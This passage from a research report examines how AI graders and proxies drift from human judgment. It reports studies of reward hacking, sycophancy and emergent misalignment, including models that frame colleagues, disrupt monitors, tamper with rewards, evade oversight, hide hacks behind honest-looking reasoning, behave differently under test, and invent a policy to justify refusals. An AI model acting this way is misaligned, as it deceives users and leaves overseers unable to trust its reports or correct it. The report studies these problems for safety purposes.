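- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model thought that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

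OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It therefore mostly recorded the same momentary approval that the training had rewarded, and could not serve as an independent check on the thumbs signal. The expert testers were the only check likely to make different errors from that signal.

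The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

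The episode fits the view that sycophancy starts as an error in human feedback, which later steps pass on. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its accounts don't isolate the effect of any one.

### Measurements from 2026

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of sycophancy at three points in the process. Unlike many earlier studies, this Meta study counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, for example when a model endorses a false claim. The grader was a language model, which agreed with the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 test items.

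The researchers first examined three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points; the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

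When a user's moral claim was invalid, raters' preference for agreement varied across datasets. The margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So the flaw depends on who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

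Their result narrows that explanation without refuting it. They analyzed the labels but did not train models on them, and optimization can greatly amplify a slight preference. They also point out that data full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward. In that case, the raters would have been right to prefer answers that agreed with correct users, and sycophancy would come from a later link, where the reward model extended the pattern to incorrect users.

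A second experiment shows directly that a later link can add sycophancy. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy, but several rubrics still rewarded it. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, another set of rubrics emphasized the opposite of each value.

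They then trained a small Llama model against each rubric. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to about 3 points, and it was still growing when training ended. All 20 pairs of rubrics showed a gap in the same direction. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went both ways, so the experiment shows that a friendly-sounding rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens by accident.

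The third source is a short profile of the user, which many assistants put in front of each question. It involves no training signal. Across 14 models, a profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases during the 2025 episode. A developer who measures sycophancy without a profile may therefore underestimate how often it occurs in use.

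Ratings can pass on flaws other than a bias toward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that sustained strain on raters may change what they reward, whether or not an answer agrees with the user.

### When hacking spreads to other behavior

Reward hacking worries researchers partly because a model that learns one hack may also learn to behave badly in other ways. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and recommended theft as a way to make money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in general.

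In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. Models that learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's production training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce this with publicly available models and training methods. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes the attempt.

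Four open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were trained on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that discussed them. A third setting accidentally combined the documents and the prompt.

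With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models did, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The effect on other behavior was inconsistent. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on four tests, using the run with the highest average misalignment listed for each setting.

| Setting | Model | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
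|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test, in which the model could shift blame onto a colleague. Rates were low elsewhere, and in the combined setting the largest model became significantly less misaligned than its baseline. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter judge than Anthropic had. The original graders had sometimes counted gibberish or philosophical discussion as misaligned when scoring small models. Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from how they measured misalignment.

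The documents also make the results harder to interpret. In two of the four models, training on them increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Some of the misalignment in those two models therefore came from the documents, though it might otherwise be attributed to rewarding the models for hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had already found that such documents can raise or lower a model's rate of hacking, even if they contain no demonstrations.

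Golechha and colleagues suspect that their three loopholes were too easy to memorize. A model trained on many different loopholes may do better to learn a general habit of looking for them, which seems more likely to spread to other behavior. A separate experiment suggests that hacking can spread at least to other hacking. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless examples of hacking went on to hack in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

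The replication also found an unexpected side effect of the KL penalty. Some models trained with the penalty still hacked, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without it more often reasoned openly about the hack. Golechha and colleagues tested this in only a few runs, so they treat it as something to investigate further.

### Inoculation prompting

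One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model draws a conclusion about itself. If it keeps doing things it associates with bad behavior, training may push it toward acting like a bad model in general. Context can change that, as in work by Evans and colleagues, where a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming broadly misaligned.

Inoculation prompting applies this idea to training. The developer includes an instruction in the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behavior, so the model is following instructions when it misbehaves. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In an example Anthropic gave in October 2025, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of hacked tests, using prompts that asked for hacks, and the model did not learn to hack.

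Inoculation prompting aims to limit what else a model learns from cheating, but it leaves the faulty score unchanged. During reinforcement learning, a program that cheats still passes the tests, so the model is still rewarded for cheating. The technique is therefore useful mainly as a second defense, for loopholes the developer has failed to find.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported fairly clear results with inoculation prompting, but the UK replication did not. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request not to hack to a request to hack. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. On the tests about monitors and colleagues, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the technique is supposed to achieve. However, the replication used one small model, trained with a KL penalty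 that may have left less misalignment to prevent.

### Misconduct that depends on a grader

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a developer makes little effort to prevent hacking. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew were hackable. The model cheated in training, and in simulated security tests it took serious unauthorized actions against outside systems to get a higher score. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The model they started from never attacked outside systems in these tests.

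The same model appeared aligned when no grader was visible. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. They found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task.

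In this model, misconduct spread widely among graded tasks but apparently not beyond them, whereas in the study by Evans and colleagues it spread to ordinary conversation. This is partly reassuring for people who ask such a model for advice. It is a problem for developers who rely on standard alignment tests, because a model can pass them and still be dangerous on graded work. It is also unclear how the model would treat a task at work that only resembles a graded one.

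According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman has suggested an explanation that connects reward hacking to sycophancy. He distinguishes tasks with automatic graders, which a model can hack, from tasks with looser rubrics, where a model can only flatter or subtly manipulate the grader. He thinks models correctly treat people as more like the rubric graders, so their misbehavior toward people is subtler. If he is right, similar pressure to score well could lead a model to rewrite tests in a coding environment and to flatter users in a conversation. Models that learn to deceive judges, like the one that invented a platform policy to justify its refusals, fall between these two cases.

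The writer Nostalgebraist instead distinguishes reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, needs no planning, and he expects it to carry over from training into everyday use. An elaborate plan to cheat makes sense only where it raises a score, so he expects such plans to appear only in graded tasks. On this view, sycophancy would behave like a reflex and turn up everywhere. His evidence is mostly his own experience of using the models, so this is a hypothesis that others still need to test.

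The study by Qi and colleagues shows that training on hackable environments can cause severe misconduct, but not that it caused any particular real incident. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, after an evaluation setup mistakenly gave them internet access. One model in particular kept dismissing strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found examples of such biased reasoning in its training records, but these did not become more frequent during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

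### Why some models hack more than others

Reinforcement learning on flawed tests doesn't always teach models to hack them. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and expected models to learn to exploit them. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

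The setup measures the error of a single link unusually directly. Each problem has an exploitable verifier and a secure one, and the difference between their scores is the error that the exploitable verifier adds. This difference still needs interpretation, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the problem with bugs that the weaker tests missed. In those cases, the policy gained from the verifier's error without really exploiting it.

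EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look for loopholes, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were equally able to hack, but they differed in how readily they did it unprompted.

Released models differ even more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with post-training style. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate example answers.

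In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) published a wider comparison. It funded the work itself, but it also does private testing for AI developers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

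The test used only 25 scenarios. If we cautiously count each scenario as one trial, the standard error is about 4 points for a rate of 4.1% and about 10 points for a rate of 62.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% could easily be chance, but the difference between either of them and 62.8% is unlikely to be. Lack of skill is also unlikely to explain the low rates, since they come from the newest models of two leading developers.

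Training is the most plausible explanation, and the one Gray Swan gives. But models from different companies differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show which part of training matters. EleutherAI's experiment is better evidence on that point, because its two models were trained on the same examples and still behaved differently. Something in their earlier training must have made one more inclined to hack.

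Gray Swan advises aiming for a hacking rate very close to zero, because agents encounter opportunities to hack many times a day. If an agent encounters 50 independent opportunities, the chance that it hacks at least once is 88% at a rate of 4.1%, and still 33% at a rate of 0.8%.

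## How to measure what survives of the human criterion

A hacking rate counts only the misconduct that testers thought to look for. A developer also needs to know how much of an ordinary score increase reflects improvement that people would recognize. Nobody can observe the human criterion directly, so any such measurement compares the grader used in training with a more trusted one, usually people with more time, information or expertise than the original raters.

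Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers from the advice assistant. The developer picks 200 of the answers at random and has careful reviewers pass or fail them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Reviewers pass | Reviewers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 131 | 29 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

### Agreement at each link

The judge and the reviewers agree on 166 of the 200 answers, or 83%. That is less impressive than it looks, since a judge that passed everything would agree with the reviewers 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

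κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge passed 80% of answers and the reviewers independently passed 68%, they would agree on 60.8% of answers by chance (0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two graders, missing grades, and ordered scales, where confusing a 1 with a 5 is worse than confusing a 4 with a 5. Alpha pools everyone's grades before calculating the disagreement expected by chance, so it also counts a difference in leniency as disagreement. Here it is 0.56, almost the same as kappa.

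Neither statistic separates false passes from false fails. The judge passed 29 answers that the reviewers failed, and failed only five that they passed. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more for agents, because they can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail leads to a retry. They recommend the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the judge passes. In the example it is 29 out of 64, or 45%, which is high for a judge with 83% agreement.

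If the judge will choose between answers to the same question, the developer should also measure agreement within each question. Landesberg recommends reporting how often the judge picks the best answer and how much of the possible gain it captures. In a test with two candidates, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61% when GPT-5 compared the answers directly instead of scoring them separately.

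According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty. But a single check before training is not enough. Suppose the developer trains the assistant against the judge until the judge passes 99% of its answers, then audits 200 new ones. The judge and the reviewers both pass 125, only the judge passes 73, only the reviewers pass one, and neither passes the last one. Kappa has fallen from 0.57 to 0.01 and alpha to −0.20, while the false-pass rate has risen to 99%.

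Although the judge has not changed, training has made its old mistakes common, so the first audit no longer describes the answers users get. An agreement figure applies only to a specific judge and set of outputs, so the developer has to measure it again on the optimized policy's outputs.

In a longer chain, the developer can compute these statistics for each pair of neighboring proxies, such as the raters and the reward model. Because errors at different links can add up or cancel out, the developer also needs to compare the last proxy directly with the reviewers.

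### Correcting the judge's score

The reviewers passed 12 percentage points fewer of the audited answers than the judge did. The developer can subtract that difference from the judge's score on all 10,000:

80% − 12 points = 68%

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the differences between the reviewers' and the judge's grades have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × 0.4/√200, or about 5.5 percentage points. The 10,000 judge verdicts add almost nothing to this margin, because there are so many of them.

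This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines many automated predictions with a few trusted labels. An inaccurate judge widens the margin of error, but the estimate remains valid and unbiased.

The judge's 10,000 verdicts only narrow the margin from 6.5 points to 5.5. The 200 human grades alone would also have given an estimate of 68%. To reach 5.5 points without the judge, the developer would have needed about 280 human grades, so the verdicts add as much precision as roughly 80 more human grades. A judge that made fewer mistakes would add more.

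The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The developer drew the audited answers at random from the same 10,000. Auditing only answers that users complained about would make the judge look worse than it is.
- The developer did not tune the judge on the audited answers, which would make it look better than it is.
- The reviewers' grades are the right target. If they also like flattery, the corrected figure still includes their error.
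- The sample is large enough for the quantity of interest. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 contains none.

The correction also doesn't carry over to another policy. After training, the judge passes 99% of answers. Subtracting the old 12 points would give 87%, but the reviewers pass only 63%.

### The proxy gap under optimization

Wahi defines the proxy gap of a policy π as its average proxy score minus its average true reward:

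g(π) = proxy score − true reward

A gap at the start of training may only mean the judge is lenient. Wahi suggests reporting g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy, to show how much optimization has added to the gap. This difference equals the rise in the proxy score minus the rise in true reward, so it measures how much of the apparent improvement isn't real.

The table shows an invented training run, with an audit of 200 answers at each checkpoint.

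| Checkpoint | Judge passes | Reviewers pass (corrected estimate) | Gap, in points | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 68% | 12 | 0 |
| First | 88% | 73% | 15 | 3 |
| Second | 95% | 74% | 21 | 9 |
| Third | 99% | 63% | 36 | 24 |

By the second checkpoint, the judge's pass rate has risen by 15 points and the reviewers' by 6, so the assistant has improved, but 9 points of the apparent gain are illusory. A growing gap is a warning about the score and does not by itself show that quality has fallen, so Wahi also wants developers to report the proxy score and the true reward separately.

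The gap between the proxy's score and the reviewers' pass rate is only meaningful if both use the same scale. Two pass rates do, but a reward model's score of 7.9 has no fixed relation to a pass rate of 68%, and multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten would change the gap without changing the answers. The developer can use the first audit to fit a curve that converts each score into the probability that a reviewer would pass the answer. The same curve should then be used for later checkpoints, because fitting a new one each time would force the average gap back to zero and hide the change the developer wants to measure.

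Causal judge evaluation builds on this kind of calibration. It converts judge scores into predicted human grades and uses them to compare policies, either on fresh answers or by reweighting answers from an earlier policy. The comparison is valid only if a given judge score means the same thing for each policy. A developer can test this by having people grade some of the new policy's answers and checking whether the predictions are right on average. In the invented run, the third checkpoint would fail that test badly.

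There is also a mathematical limit on how fast the gap can grow. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

For pass-or-fail grades, the error ranges from −1 to 1, so M is 2. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the gap can change by at most 14 points. But moving the restaurant answers from 50% to 90% encouraging had a KL divergence of 0.37, which raises the limit to 86 points. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very small changes to a policy, and the developer has to measure the gap after larger ones.

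The reviewers' pass rates are the most useful column in the table. Plotted against optimization pressure, they show whether quality is still rising, has leveled off or has begun to fall. Gold-judge experiments plot the same curve using a model instead of reviewers, so they miss any error that the gold judge shares with the proxy model.

Measuring a human curve precisely takes many audited answers. In the example, the fall of 11 points between the second and third checkpoints is slightly larger than its margin of error, which is about 9 points. The rise of 6 points between the start and the second checkpoint is smaller than its margin of 8, so these audits aren't enough to establish that training helped at all. The developer would need around 350 audited answers at each of those two checkpoints to reduce the margin to 6. Using the same questions at each checkpoint would also help, because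 some questions are harder than others.

### Replacing one link at a time

By the third checkpoint the gap is 36 points. Suppose that in this chain a model writes a rubric for each question, a large judge applies it, and a small judge learns to copy the large judge. To find where the gap comes from, the developer can grade the same answers several times, replacing one part of the chain each time.

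| Who grades the answers | Pass rate | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge with the rubric | 99% | |
| Large judge with the rubric | 90% | 9 points |
| Reviewers applying the rubric | 84% | 6 points |
| Reviewers using their own judgment | 63% | 21 points |

Each row starts where the previous one ended, so the drops add up to the whole gap. The rubric accounts for more than half of it here. Replacing the small judge with a perfect grader that followed the same rubric would remove at most 15 of the 36 points. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the original.

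Averages can hide errors that cancel. If the large judge wrongly passes 20 answers that the small one fails, and wrongly fails 20 that the small one passes, the two pass rates are equal and the drop is zero. The developer should also count the disagreements in each direction. To measure some of the error in the first link, the developer could replace the reviewers with financial advisers who have an hour for each answer.

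Regrading existing answers shows which errors this policy has exploited. It can't show what would happen after a repair, because a policy trained against a better rubric may exploit a different flaw. To learn that, the developer has to train a second policy with one link replaced and have reviewers compare the two policies' answers. This requires a training run for each link, so regrading is a sensible way to decide which replacement to try first.

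### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems taken from bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program checks whether it passes the project's tests. In practice, the project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, and they also care about things the tests don't cover, such as whether the code is easy to read.

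METR (2026) measured the difference by having maintainers judge patches instead of the tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

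After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem.

Without the adjustment, the difference is 34.9 points, but part of that comes from maintainers' disagreement with earlier decisions about the same code. Dividing by 68% assumes that this disagreement affects human and AI patches in the same proportion, which is reasonable but hard to check. METR also asked how far each patch had progressed toward being mergeable, and found similar results when it counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as a success.

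The study also estimates how the gap changes as models improve. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). So the gap itself is well established, but the evidence that it is growing is weak. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models had a chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

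The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

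OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% applies only to those. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI chose problems where flawed tests were likely, and a patch that fails an unfair test may still have other faults that a maintainer would reject.

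A benchmark can overrate some work and underrate other work, so its net error may be small even if many individual verdicts are wrong. But a policy trained on those verdicts would learn from each one separately.

### Experts grading their own research question

Tests at least give a definite result for code. Open-ended research is usually checked by peer review, which is itself a noisy proxy. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

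Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, propose "shadow evaluations". They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade what the agent produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

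The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They failed mostly on judgment. They proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the negative results as general findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. A benchmark with a fixed score would have measured the engineering but missed most of what went wrong.

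The study also compares AI reviewers with experts. The agents had a separate AI reviewer assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reviews included many of the experts' main criticisms, but also so many minor ones that the agents gave the main ones no special weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results don't establish the AI reviewer's accuracy, since both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and measuring the AI reviewer's agreement with experts would require some good papers too.

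Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Both models are several months old, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. The method will be more informative once some results are good, because the authors' grades can then separate better work from worse.

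### Drift indices

Audits take time, so developers may want a number they can compute automatically after every round of training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for systems that repeatedly revise their own work. It compares a new output with the original one:

index = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, and the lexical part compares their vocabulary. The structural part compares features such as length and lists, and the distributional part compares whole collections of outputs. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human labels of drift on a small set of tasks and set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

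Despite its name, the index measures change, whether good or bad. Suppose the assistant rewrites a sound but rambling answer as a clear list with the same advice. If the four parts come to 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 0.4, the index is 0.45 and the alarm goes off. Now suppose the assistant changes "you could lose everything" to "you could not lose everything". This reverses the meaning but keeps the layout and nearly all the words. If the parts come to 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, the index is only 0.04.

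The paper's own results include an example of the second problem. Sahoo and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. On the 63 tasks that tested truthfulness, the average index was 0.35, well below the threshold that would have signaled a problem. Separate checks for specific faults found 170 rule violations on the same tasks, including 91 cases of fabrication.

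Other figures in the paper are hard to interpret. It reports in one place that 173 of the 189 tasks (91.5%) converged, and in another that 72.5% did not converge within 20 rounds. More fundamentally, Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that an index of distance from a baseline can't reveal that the baseline was already misaligned. If the first version of the assistant flattered users, a later version that flattered them in the same way would score close to zero.

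A drift index can still help decide when to audit. A sudden jump means the outputs have changed and earlier agreement figures may no longer apply. A low value is not a good reason to skip the audit.

### Why a test used for training stops being a test

Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are sound and half are flawed, and a test passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Passing is good evidence that a model is sound, because 82% of the models that pass are. If the developer trains the models on the test until 90% of the flawed ones pass too, only 50% of the models that pass are sound, the same share as among all the candidates, so passing is no longer evidence.

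Training on the test may still be the right choice. If it also raises the share of sound models from 50% to 90%, then 90% of the models that pass are sound, up from 82%. But the developer can no longer use the test to check whether that happened, because sound and flawed models now pass it equally often. The developer needs a second test that was not used in training.

A test loses value more gradually when developers use it only to choose among models. In the invented training run, a developer would probably release the second checkpoint because it had the highest audited pass rate, 74%. That figure is slightly too optimistic because choosing the highest score favors checkpoints that scored well partly by chance, as happens in automated search. A fresh audit would correct it. Wahi warns that even a single overall score leaks information about a test if it repeatedly influences which version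 the developer keeps. The held-out benchmarks in Anthropic's August 2026 study avoided this during the search because the agents never saw them.

Fresh questions and fresh judges protect against different problems, as Wahi also notes. New questions can expose memorized answers, and a new judge can expose a style that the old judge always overrates, but neither change catches the other problem. Wahi describes another safeguard, a "canary" question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives the official answer has probably seen the answer key, although a coincidence or a bug could also explain the match.

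Models can also train on a test by accident. SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included details about it memorized from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

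A model that has never seen a test may still recognize it as one and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though its absolute rates differed from those in real use. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that try to provoke bad behavior, because each method has different weaknesses.

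### An outside review of a risk report

A developer's overall safety assessment is also a proxy. It turns many tests and observations into a few conclusions, and the people who write it usually chose the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. One of its numbered supporting claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

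METR reviewed two parts of the report. In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data for this review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. With access to the underlying data, METR could question where Anthropic had placed its models relative to that threshold, as well as whether its argument was sound.

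The earlier review, from October, covered misalignment, and its reviewers had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had no independent way to check the evidence or look for what Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced a higher level of access for independent evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

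## Does more automation have to weaken the link?

An outside review puts human judgment back into a process that models increasingly run. The case that automation must loosen the connection between the human criterion, H, and the score a developer optimizes has four premises:

1. Automation puts a proxy where human judgment used to be.
2. The errors of successive proxies add up and do not cancel.
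3. Automation raises optimization pressure, which exploits those errors.
4. Too little fresh human evidence enters the process to correct the drift.

Each of the four premises is true of some pipelines, and developers have remedies for all of them. The conclusion can also be false for a pipeline even if some of the premises are true of it. For example, heavy optimization of a flawed proxy may be tolerable if people correct the result often enough.

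### A proxy in place of human judgment

Automation usually replaces a judgment that was already a proxy, as with InstructGPT's contractors, so the fair comparison is between the new proxy and the old one. Suppose the errors at each step are independent, so the correlations multiply. If a hurried rater's choices correlate 0.6 with H and a reward model's scores correlate 0.9 with those choices, the scores correlate 0.54 with H. If a careful written specification correlates 0.8 with H and a judge's verdicts correlate 0.8 with the specification, the verdicts correlate 0.64 with H, even though no person looks at the answers.

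Proof checkers are the best case for automation. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and they apply the same standard however many proofs they check. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in October 2026 that AI systems had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a month. Mathematics is also the field where automated checks come closest to H.

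A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and states the requirement as "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Writing such requirements takes expert time, and nobody knows how to write them for most of an AI assistant's work.

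For advice, the realistic alternative to a rater is a written rubric. Someone writing a rubric with a day to think may decide that every answer should mention the possible loss, while a rater with two minutes may pick the warmer answer. But an omission in the rubric affects every answer the judge grades, whereas one rater's oversight affects only a few. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, even a strong judge could not make up for what the rubric left out.

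### Errors that add up

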